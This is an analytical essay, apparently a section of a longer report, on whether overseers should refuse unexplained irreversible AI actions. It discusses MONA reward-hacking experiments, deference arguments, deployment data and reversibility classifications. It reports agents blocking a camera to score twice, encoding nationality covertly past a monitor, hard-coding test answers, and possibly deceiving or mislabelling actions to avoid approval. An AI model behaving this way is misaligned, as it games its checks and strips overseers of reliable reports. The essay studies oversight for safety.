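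The third experiment used a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw the box go in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. The team varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of steps ahead it optimised. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time, did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. Random errors in the approval made the agent less reliable at the task, but even with large errors the team could find a horizon at which it mostly succeeded without reward hacking. MONA also trained the behaviour out of an agent that already blocked the camera, so it can do more than keep agents from discovering such tricks.

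The approval in this game came from a computed solution that played exactly as intended, which no real overseer could match. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, first checked the data that the team had released for a neural-network version of the game. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never hacked. Heath then tried less perfect approval from two simple models trained on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict reward hacking.

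The best agent with this learned approval never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer. Checking the released data also provides weaker evidence than repeating the original training would.

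All of these tasks are artificial, and the team designed them to make reward hacking easy to see. The team also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to make two agents collude. The agents did not collude, so the team could not test whether MONA would prevent collusion. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

### When outcomes decide the approval

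A variation on the loan experiment produced the finding that most directly challenges the rule. The team kept the training myopic but changed the source of the approval. In the original experiment, a model judged each summary. In the variation, a frozen model, which was no longer learning, used the summary to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

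The reward hacking came back even though the training gave the agent no credit for its own later decisions. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

An outcome reflects all of an action's effects, however they came about. A summary that hinted at nationality led to a better score, so it was approved even though no one had read it and judged it good. An overseer who judges the summary itself can reward only the qualities they notice, so they wouldn't reward a hint they missed. Rewarding an agent for results also rewards it for influencing whoever or whatever produces those results.

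This depends on the score being wrong. The loan data treated nationality as the right basis for a decision, which the team did not want. Rewarding results causes no such problem in a game like Go. The finding also comes from one invented task with two steps, so it shows that this kind of reward hacking can return, but not how often it would.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to arrive at approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Methods lower in the table base approval more on outcomes.

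| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Rules out steps whose use they cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that the AI will earn it by unwanted means |
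| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator, and uses the consequences | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the AI finish the task in reality, and uses the score | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and it is the closest to a rule of refusing whatever the overseer does not understand. An overseer who deferred to unexplained actions and then trained the AI on their outcomes would be using the last method in the table.

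This is a problem for Christiano's low-stakes argument, which is part of the case for the rule. The argument depends on developers scoring an AI's decisions correctly when they retrain it. If the score is faulty, retraining may teach the AI to score higher by making losses look small, without making it any better at the task.

An overseer could reduce the AI's incentive to shape the results of its actions by using results only to decide whether to undo an action, and by training the AI only on judgements made before the results came in. Some of the incentive would probably remain, because people who have seen good results judge the next proposal more kindly, and developers tend to keep systems whose results look good.

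An overseer can also make mistakes when judging an action by the outcome they imagine. Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in 2020, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they can imagine the finished book selling well, but they do not realise that it will be propaganda for AI. Their approval then rewards the first step of a long plan that they would have rejected if they had understood it.

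The danger is that an overseer may predict that such a plan will succeed without understanding how. An overseer who can't predict its success won't reward it, and neither will one who understands how it would succeed. Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in this case but thought it unlikely, except where the overseer relies on something like a prediction market. Filan was less sure. For example, if an AI proposes to set up a company to pursue some target, an overseer may reasonably predict that the company will hit the target but have no idea how.

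### Refusing an action is different from training an agent

MONA changes which actions an agent learns to propose. If nobody can see the use of a step, the agent gets no extra reward for it, but nothing stops the trained agent from taking it. Under a strict permission rule, the overseer blocks the step but doesn't change the agent.

The permission rule would not have stopped the reward hacking in the loan experiment. The ordinary agents' summaries looked normal and the monitor rarely flagged them, so an overseer who refused only what they did not understand would have approved them. MONA succeeded because its agents never learned to write such summaries.

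In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, such an overseer let through only 25 of the 500 bad ones. If training on results had taught the system to make 40% of its bad proposals look sensible, the overseer would have let through 200.

A strict permission rule would therefore probably work better for an agent trained with MONA. Even then, the agent would have an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer. Asking the agent for its reasons may produce good ones, but it also gives the agent a chance to learn which reasons persuade the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its actions before approval can make this kind of single-step hacking more likely.

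The experiments' implications for the rule depend on whether the results of a system's actions are used to train it. If an overseer lets a finished system make an unexplained change and checks the result the next day, the system learns nothing from the check unless somebody feeds the result back into its training. But a system that has already learned from results may have learned to influence them, so a good result is weaker evidence that its next unexplained action will be good.

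### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. In the coding experiment, an agent could pass even good tests with a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and prevent, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead people within one step.

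The size of a step therefore matters. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which they think a model cannot cause catastrophic harm or "set up a plan that you cannot recover from". For an agent on a research task, he imagined judging its approach after perhaps an hour of work instead of judging the final result after a day. Developers would have to work out beforehand what a model could do in one step, so MONA also depends on someone predicting which actions people could recover from.

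Developers can also let the agent optimise over several steps before relying on the overseer's approval. With a horizon of M steps, the agent learns to maximise its rewards over roughly the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of the resulting state. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but also leaves more room for reward hacking. In a version of the camera game where blocking the camera took more boxes, the team could safely use a longer horizon. Outside such a game, developers do not know how many steps a reward hack would take, so they would have to guess cautiously.

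MONA's immediate reward can also come from real results, as long as they arrive within the step. A supporter of MONA could therefore accept some quick feedback, as the rule does. They would object to letting an agent learn from results it has had several steps to influence.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and developers should first try to get better at detecting reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where people could not tolerate even rare failures disguised by the AI and did not trust their monitor to catch them all. They argued that training an AI against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor cannot detect survives.

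MONA can also make an agent less capable. Its developers concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, but they do not think MONA limits an agent to human ability. They prove that if the approval for a step equals the score an expert could expect by taking over afterwards, the agent will score at least as well as the expert would alone. Real overseers can only estimate that score, and the proof concerns the measured reward, which may be faulty.

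Lindner was optimistic because he thinks judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself, so he expects that an agent could learn from his approval to do better research than he does. Filan suggested testing this in Go by training a program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the experiment but did not think DeepMind should run it at that point.

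## The case for wider deference and the capability the rule gives up

Many of the decisions where a more capable AI could be most useful fail at least one of the rule's two conditions. A research programme may take years to show results, a new drug may harm some patients permanently, and a country that builds a railway in the wrong place cannot get the money back. An overseer who follows the rule refuses such an action if they cannot see the reason for it, even if the AI has been right about many other things. A less strict overseer would treat the AI's record as evidence about its next action and would sometimes allow the action on that evidence alone.

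### Deferring to an authority because of its record

People already defer to each other in this way. Most patients cannot follow all the reasons for their doctor's diagnosis, and they accept it because they think doctors are usually right. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a strong form of this deference in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argued that if someone has good grounds for treating another person as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons about it, rather than be weighed with them as more evidence. She calls this a *pre-emptive* reason. McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first examples concern people who trust the way someone else forms beliefs in some field more than they trust their own way. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski emphasises that conscientious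 self-reflection is central to the 2012 book, so she is not recommending blind faith.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this view to AI systems that outperform human experts. He rejects the view, but first sets out the main argument for it, the "track-record" argument. According to this argument, if an authority reliably does better than you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its answer, and mixing in your own judgement will only make you less accurate.

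Suppose a diagnostic system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 cases they will disagree about 230 times, and the system will be right in 190 of those disagreements. A doctor who always followed the system would be right 950 times, while one who followed it in a random half of the disagreements would be right only 875 times.

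Lange objects that users may assume a system with such a good record has already considered everything they know, even when it hasn't. An AI system also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users of a mistake. And a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained answer has no basis for reasoning further.

He proposes that users should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

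- the question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the example, suppose that in 20 of the 230 disagreements the doctor knows something nobody entered into the system, and is right in 15 of those 20. Overriding the system in only those 20 cases raises the number of correct answers from 950 to 960.

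Lange's four grounds for holding back don't include being unable to see the AI's reason, so an overseer who applied his account to actions would defer to the AI on many that the rule blocks. But Lange is mainly concerned with what people should believe, whereas an overseer decides what to allow. In the earlier warehouse example, the overseer could believe that the old contracts were probably worthless and still refuse to destroy them, because a 1% risk of error made destroying them a bad bet.

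Lange also thinks few current systems would easily qualify for default deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users would need some way to notice when one of the four situations arises. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests are among those that come close.

Other philosophers doubt that any general policy of replacing one's own reasons with an authority's can be right. In *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's reasons to their own. Sarah Wright, in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), argues that Zagzebski cannot extend the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority to beliefs,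 because political and epistemic authority differ too much. Her objection may matter less here, because an overseer's decision about an action is closer to the political case Raz had in mind.

### What doctors do without explanations

Doctors often use treatments successfully without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

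Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were at high risk of lung cancer, were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group. An overseer who approved only treatments they could explain might have refused aspirin and allowed radical mastectomies.

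Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a *prima facie* duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the AI's. They add that these systems will often be black boxes, whose workings people cannot follow.

The medical cases support a narrower kind of deference than this might suggest. Doctors could rely on aspirin without knowing how it worked because they had seen its effects in many earlier patients. They can't undo everything a drug does to the next patient, but they have good evidence of what it is likely to do. Read strictly, the rule would stop a doctor from following an AI's recommendation of a well-tested drug if the drug's effects were permanent and the doctor could not see the AI's reason for recommending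 it. This seems too strict. An overseer could reasonably allow an irreversible action if people have measured the results of many similar actions and the AI's reasons for choosing it have proved reliable in such cases.

It matters whether people have measured the accuracy of a system's predictions or the results of acting on them. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rating to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

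Even with careful measurement, this exception covers only actions that people repeat often. It could apply to a treatment that a doctor gives to thousands of similar patients, but not to a particular railway, which a government builds only once.

### Refusing can also do permanent harm

An overseer who follows the rule checks whether anybody could undo the action, but not whether anybody could undo the refusal. If a firm misses the closing date for a contract because its managers were waiting for evidence, it can no longer apply. If a town postpones its flood defences and a flood comes first, building them later won't undo the damage.

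In medicine, refusing an AI's recommendation may do as much harm as following a bad one. In a hypothetical example, 40% of patients survive a disease with standard care. An AI recommends a different treatment for each patient, and the doctors cannot see why. A good recommendation raises the patient's chance of survival to 70%, while a bad one lowers it to 10%. If 5.9% of the recommendations are bad, as in the first worked example, about 66% of patients will survive if the doctors follow the AI. Among 1,000 patients, about 265 more would die if the doctors refused.

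Some patients would die because of the AI's treatment and others because the doctors withheld it. Both kinds of death are irreversible, so reversibility gives the doctors no reason to prefer standard care, and they have to compare the likely results. Since a good recommendation helps as much as a bad one harms, they should follow the AI if its recommendation is less than 50% likely to be bad.

This is probably the looser position's best argument, but it relies on figures that the doctors may not have. They know from long experience that 40% of patients survive with standard care, but they know much less about how often an unfamiliar system gives bad advice. An overseer who started at even odds that the action was bad would end up putting the chance at 54%. At that probability, about 38% of patients would survive if the doctors followed the AI, slightly fewer than with standard care. Also,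 if every hospital uses the same system, it can make the same mistake in all of them at once, while many separate doctors are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### The pressure of competition

Refusing is a greater disadvantage when competitors accept. In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described competitive pressure as, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem" with AI safety. If everyone's property were secure, he said, people could opt out of the risk by going slowly and carefully. In practice, whoever makes faster technological progress tends to get a larger share of the world's resources.

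He thought competition explained only part of the problem. Most people want to be richer next year than this year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. He guessed that the problem might be about a third as large without competition. He also did not expect the first developers of very capable AI to have much time to be careful, because many other systems would probably be almost as good.

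A rule that blocks the most valuable long-term decisions could put its followers at a growing disadvantage. If the rule reduced a firm's growth from 5% to 3% a year, a competitor of the same size that ignored the rule would be 47% larger after twenty years. The firms that followed the rule would make a shrinking share of the world's decisions, so the rule would prevent less and less harm.

Christiano said people would have to either agree among themselves to build AI that does what they want, or make enough technical progress that they no longer have to choose between an effective system and a safe one. He did not conclude that competition should make them accept more risk. Almost any precaution puts whoever takes it at a competitive disadvantage, so pointing to competition does not help an overseer decide which precautions are worth taking. Competition is a better reason to adopt a common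 rule that binds all competitors, or to find ways of following the rule with less disadvantage, than to trust an AI more than the evidence justifies.

### How much the rule would block

How much capability the rule gives up depends on how many good actions it would block and how much they are worth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence about the number of such actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which customers use to build its AI model, Claude, into their own software. A tool call is a single action by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude itself classified each call.

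Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably lower than 73%.

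The rule could give up a lot of value even though only about 8,000 of nearly a million calls were irreversible, because that 0.8% of calls may account for far more than 0.8% of the value. For example, an agent building a program might make 992 calls to edit files and run tests, which the team can reverse, and eight irreversible calls to release the program to customers. If the overseer blocks those eight calls, the customers get nothing. If each irreversible call were worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the eight would account for 89% of the total value. Irreversible calls could also be worth much less, if they were only routine emails. Anthropic did not estimate what any of the calls were worth.

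Reversible calls can also add up to something irreversible. Anthropic judged each call separately and could not reconstruct the longer tasks they belonged to. A five-year research programme might consist almost entirely of calls that people could reverse one by one, such as searches and calculations, but nobody could recover the five years. The 0.8% figure also excludes reversible calls that an overseer following the rule would refuse because their results would come too late, and the study did not measure how many there were.

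The sample also shows what people currently use Claude for, which may differ from what a much more capable system could do. It includes no calls from running drug programmes or railways, because nobody has handed that work to an agent yet. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, the sample over-represents work that needs many small steps, such as repeated edits to the same files. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to be security evaluations.

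Anthropic found clearer evidence of how people's trust changes with experience. In Claude Code, its programming agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people switching from approving each step to watching for problems.

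Wider deference also seems to have worked well inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

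However, these users were mostly writing software, so they could often test the agent's work and restore an earlier version if it failed. Their growing trust is what one would expect under the rule, and it is weak evidence for deferring when nobody can check or undo the result. Anthropic leaves open whether trust will grow the same way in other fields, and says it could grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 also concerns programming.

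In the API data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic therefore opposes laws that would require people to approve every action, and thinks it matters more whether they can monitor an agent and intervene. That advice suits actions that someone can still stop or correct, but it doesn't help if the person starts monitoring after an irreversible action.

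### Where a good record stops helping

A long record can justify a surprising amount of trust. If a system has succeeded n times without failing, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it fails next time at 1/(n + 2). The formula assumes that the overseer started with no idea of the failure rate and that the next action is of the same kind as earlier ones. After 100 successes, the probability is just under 1%, which would be barely low enough to justify destroying the warehouse's old contracts.

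But someone must first establish that the 100 earlier actions succeeded. If each was a five-year research strategy, even a laboratory that ran them all at once would wait five years for the results, and by then its developers would probably have replaced the system. People can build a track record quickly only from tasks with quick results. To apply that record to slow decisions, an overseer has to assume that the AI will do as well on them as it did on the quick tasks.

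Even a small doubt that success on quick tasks carries over to slow ones limits what a record of quick tasks can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the record reveals nothing about slow tasks, and that if so, 30% of the AI's slow proposals are bad. The overseer then cannot put the probability that a slow proposal is bad below 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, however many quick tasks the AI completes successfully. Only evidence about slow tasks themselves, or about how well the record carries over to them, could lower this minimum.

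A 3% risk is still low enough for many decisions. If a slow proposal would gain 10, it would be worth accepting on average as long as a bad one would lose less than about 323. The rule would still block it, which is a real drawback. But 3% would be far too high for the warehouse contracts, where a mistake would lose 1,000.

Reward hacking is one reason to expect an AI to perform differently on the two kinds of task. An AI that has learned to produce work that merely looks good could have an excellent record where people can check its work and a poor one elsewhere. This is an example of the first of Lange's four situations, in which the question lies outside the field where people have tested the system.

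### Hidden reasons to deceive

In *Sceptical theism and divine lies* (2010), the philosopher Erik Wielenberg develops in detail the earlier objection that a mind with hidden good reasons may also have hidden reasons to deceive. He argues that if failing to find a reason for God to allow some evil does not show that he lacks one, then failing to find a reason for him to lie does not show that he lacks one either. Sceptical theists must therefore either doubt what God says or give up this defence against the argument from evil. Doubting what God says is unattractive for any religion that claims to know certain things only because God has revealed them.

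For AI, the objection applies to what a system says as well as what it does. An overseer who can't understand a proposal may ask the AI whether it is safe, but answering is also an action, and the overseer may be unable to see the reasons for it. Even a well-meaning AI might mislead the overseer if it calculated that this was for their own good.

Some sceptical theists reply that they need only the modest claim that people have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know of are representative of all there are. This claim is enough to block the inference from "I see no reason" to "there is no reason", and they deny that it leads to general distrust.

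Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, accepts much of this reply and revises his argument. He now attributes the distrust to two other things. The first is the amount of suffering that nobody can explain, which suggests that people generally have little understanding of why God acts, a view he calls "opaque theism". The second is that, on his reading of the Bible, God has deceived people about the future before. He cites a passage in which Jesus appears to tell his disciples that the end of the age will come in their lifetimes.

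Wielenberg thinks obscure reasons and past deceptions do much more damage together than either does alone. If God had sometimes deceived people but they usually understood why, they could check whether the same motive was present this time. If his reasons were obscure but he had never deceived anyone, people could perhaps infer from his record that he was reliable. When both are present, they cannot tell his honest statements from his dishonest ones. Wielenberg compares this to ordering coffee from a waiter who has poisoned other customers for reasons nobody understands. The customer has no proof that this cup is poisoned, but can no longer presume that it is safe.

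The revised argument is more favourable to the looser position than the original, because it allows people to trust an AI whose reasons are obscure but whose record is clean. It also gives overseers a definite reason to withdraw that trust, since a few proven deceptions by a system they cannot understand would cast doubt on all its other assurances. But a record may look clean only because nobody has discovered the deceptions, and people would be unlikely to discover them on tasks they cannot check.

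It also matters how often the overseer cannot explain what the AI does. Wielenberg remarks that if people could explain every evil except one, they could reasonably assume that there was a good reason for that one too. Similarly, an overseer who has understood and approved nearly everything an AI does has some reason to trust the rare action it can't explain. In the first worked example, an unexplained action by a near equal had a 33% probability of being bad, because the overseer started by assuming that 5% of all the AI's actions were bad. If long experience had lowered that starting figure to 0.1%, the probability would be about 0.9%. The looser position is therefore weakest in fields where the overseer understands almost nothing the AI does, which is where its supporters most need it.

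### Ways to lower the cost

An overseer can keep the rule and still recover some of the lost capability, often by changing the action so that it passes. The simplest change is to keep a copy. In the warehouse, destroying the contracts would have saved 10 but risked losing 1,000. If the firm first paid 4 to scan them, a good decision to destroy the originals would still gain 6. A bad one would cost perhaps 10, with 4 for scanning and 6 to find and certify the documents. The break-even probability rises from about 1% to 37.5%, so an overseer with a 5.9% suspicion can accept the proposal. The expected gain is about 5, roughly half of the 10 the firm would have saved if it had known the contracts were worthless.

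The firm would have to keep the scans for as long as anyone might need the contracts. Copies also protect only things that people can copy, so they would not help with an email that a customer has already read or a drug that a patient has already taken.

For slow decisions, a trial run can help even if its result is far from conclusive. In the earlier example, a laboratory's AI recommends five years of work on an approach that its scientists think is hopeless. Suppose the full programme would gain 100 if the approach is good and lose 100 if it is bad, and the director thinks there is a 54% chance that it is bad. The director should refuse, because the break-even probability is 50%. But suppose a short pilot costs 5, and good approaches pass it 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If the approach passes, the probability that it is bad falls to about 23%, and the director can go ahead.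 Running the pilot first and continuing only if it succeeds has an expected value of about 21, compared with zero for refusing outright.

The whole gain comes from the difference between the two pass rates. If bad approaches also passed 80% of the time, the director would learn nothing from the pilot and would waste the 5 it cost. A successful pilot lowers the risk of committing to the programme but does not make the programme reversible, so the director must still decide whether the remaining 23% is acceptable. A strict follower of the rule would instead approve the programme a few months at a time, with a new check before each stage.

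An overseer can also save the most thorough reviews for actions that fail the rule. In the earlier example, the overseer still did not understand 8,075 of 10,000 proposals after considering the AI's explanations. If a tenth of these were slow to check or hard to undo, about 808 would need a closer review, perhaps by independent experts with several weeks to study each one. The other 7,267 could go ahead under the rule. If the experts understood half of the 760 good proposals among the 808, they would recover 380 good actions that the rule would otherwise have blocked.

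The experts would have to test the AI's claims themselves instead of relying on its explanation. Lange's conditions suggest they could start by checking whether a comparably reliable system with different blind spots disagrees, and whether the AI changes its recommendation when given relevant facts it may have missed.

An agent can help pick out the cases that need review by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops Anthropic analysed, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and a deceptive agent could avoid asking.

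Closer review may also help people keep the skills that oversight requires. Lange warns that experts who constantly defer to an AI may lose the ability to notice its mistakes, and he expects them to stay more capable if they have to keep looking for reasons to override it. If a laboratory let its AI choose every research direction for ten years, it might have no scientists left who could judge the AI's next proposal.

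## Whether people can tell in advance that an action is reversible

An overseer who follows the rule has to decide whether an unexplained action is reversible before approving it. This is usually easier than deciding whether the action is good. For example, an engineer who can't see why an AI wants an unusual memory limit for a web server still knows how to restore the old one. But reversibility also depends on facts outside the action, such as whether a backup exists, who has already seen the change, and what other people do before anyone tries to undo it.

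### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small laboratory in Singapore, sorts the actions of AI agents into five levels. The levels describe what would happen if an action went as requested, so they don't cover faults in the tool.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading from a database | Act without asking |
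| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact prior state | Saving a new version of a program's code | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
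| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

The rule would allow R0 and R1 actions if somebody could also check the outcome soon. R2 roughly corresponds to the rule's "compensable" category.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. Someone must have recorded the full prior state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

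Suppose an agent removes an employee's access to a shared folder. A log shows what access the employee had before, but if only an administrator can restore it, the action is not R1. This requirement about authority is stricter than the rule's own definition, which would count the change as reversible if an administrator was available and could easily restore access. If another agent publishes a draft report on a company's website for ten minutes, the company can restore the old page, but people may have read the report by then.

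Waghmare and Sufi also set cautious defaults. An unclassified tool counts as R4. An action with several effects takes the level of its worst one. If an action is R1 only because the agent makes a copy first, somebody must confirm that the copy exists before the action begins, or the action returns to its original level.

Other papers classify actions differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two categories, and it counts an action as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the prior state by itself from a recent snapshot. By this definition, as in Waghmare and Sufi's, sending an email is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. An overseer applying the rule would refuse an unexplained email under any of these definitions. The boundary between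 restorable and compensable actions matters more, because it determines which actions the rule allows.

### How well people agree on the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The R4 tools, which are irreversible, make up 21.5% of the total and 56.7% of the 203 tools outside R0. The labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and they don't measure what the tools did in use.

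One of the two authors, Sufi, then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This was not an independent check, because for 139 of the tools Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the AI's suggestions were also mistaken.

Agreement was much better at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The review confirmed 28 of the 34 R0 labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. It rated the other 30 R1 tools higher, half of them as R2. This is a serious problem for the rule, because R1 is the category for actions that change something but can still be undone exactly.

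Part of the disagreement was about what to count. For example, editing a shared document may automatically notify people who follow it. Under the written definitions, these incidental notices don't count, and the rating depends only on whether the agent can restore the document. A reviewer who counts the notices would rate the edit as harder to reverse. Reviewers can also differ about who is available to do the recovery and whether to allow for things going wrong. Clearer definitions would probably settle some of these cases.

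How accurate the labels need to be depends on how much the overseer trusts the AI. In the earlier warehouse example, a bad delivery schedule lost 5 if the managers could restore the old one after two days, and 1,000 if they had promised customers to keep the new one. Suppose they believe they can restore it, but there is a probability q that they have forgotten such a promise. The expected loss from a bad schedule is then

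L = (1 − q) × 5 + q × 1,000

A good schedule gains 10. If the managers think the schedule is 5.9% likely to be bad, deferring is worthwhile on average as long as L is below 160, so they can accept up to about a 16% chance of being wrong about reversibility. If they think it is 54% likely to be bad, L has to be below about 8.4, and they can accept only about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

This weakens the argument that people who disagree about an AI's honesty could still agree to let it take reversible actions. Someone who seriously suspects the AI should agree only if they are almost certain the action is reversible.

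The Model Context Protocol lets the makers of a tool attach hints about it, for example that it only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed formula to translate these hints into their five levels and could compare the results for 481 tools. The hints implied a different level for 118 of them, higher for 85 and lower for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because the formula never produces R2.

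Differences between the hints and the draft labels matter most when they change whether the agent has to ask for approval. For 20 tools, the hints implied that the agent could go ahead, but the draft labels required approval and put 14 of the 20 in R4. For another 41 tools, the hints required approval and the labels did not. The draft labels may be wrong, so neither figure is an error rate. The standard warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source, and an AI that supplied its own labels could deliberately mislabel actions.

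### Why counting tools and counting actions give different answers

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible, far below the 21.5% figure. The main reason for the gap is that a list of tools includes each tool once, however often agents use it. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends emails is irreversible. If the agent sends one email for every 124 times it uses the other tools, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are.

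The labels also measure different things. Waghmare and Sufi start from the broadest effect a tool can have, and lower the label only for narrowly defined uses. A tool that can run any database command may have a high label even if agents mostly use it to look things up. In Anthropic's study, Claude judged each call by what that call appeared to do. The two samples also come from different sets of tools, so there is no reason to expect the percentages to match.

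When Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recordings of ordinary agent runs, it would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. These requests covered compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones. Most of the runs simulated customer service for an airline, a shop or a telephone company, where much of an agent's work is changing things for customers. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without a request.

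Counting an agent's tools can also mislead people about whether a whole task is reversible. Zhai and colleagues define a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of the available tools whose actions are either harmless or can be undone exactly. If nine of a task's twelve tools fall into these two groups, its ratio is 0.75. An overseer can calculate the ratio before the agent starts, and a low ratio is a useful warning that the agent could do things nobody can undo.

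Zhai and colleagues go further and claim that, in a run of n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ratio) × n. That would be true if agents used all their tools about equally often, but they don't. The email agent above has a ratio of 0.8, so the formula gives at least 20 emails in every 100 calls, but the agent sends fewer than one.

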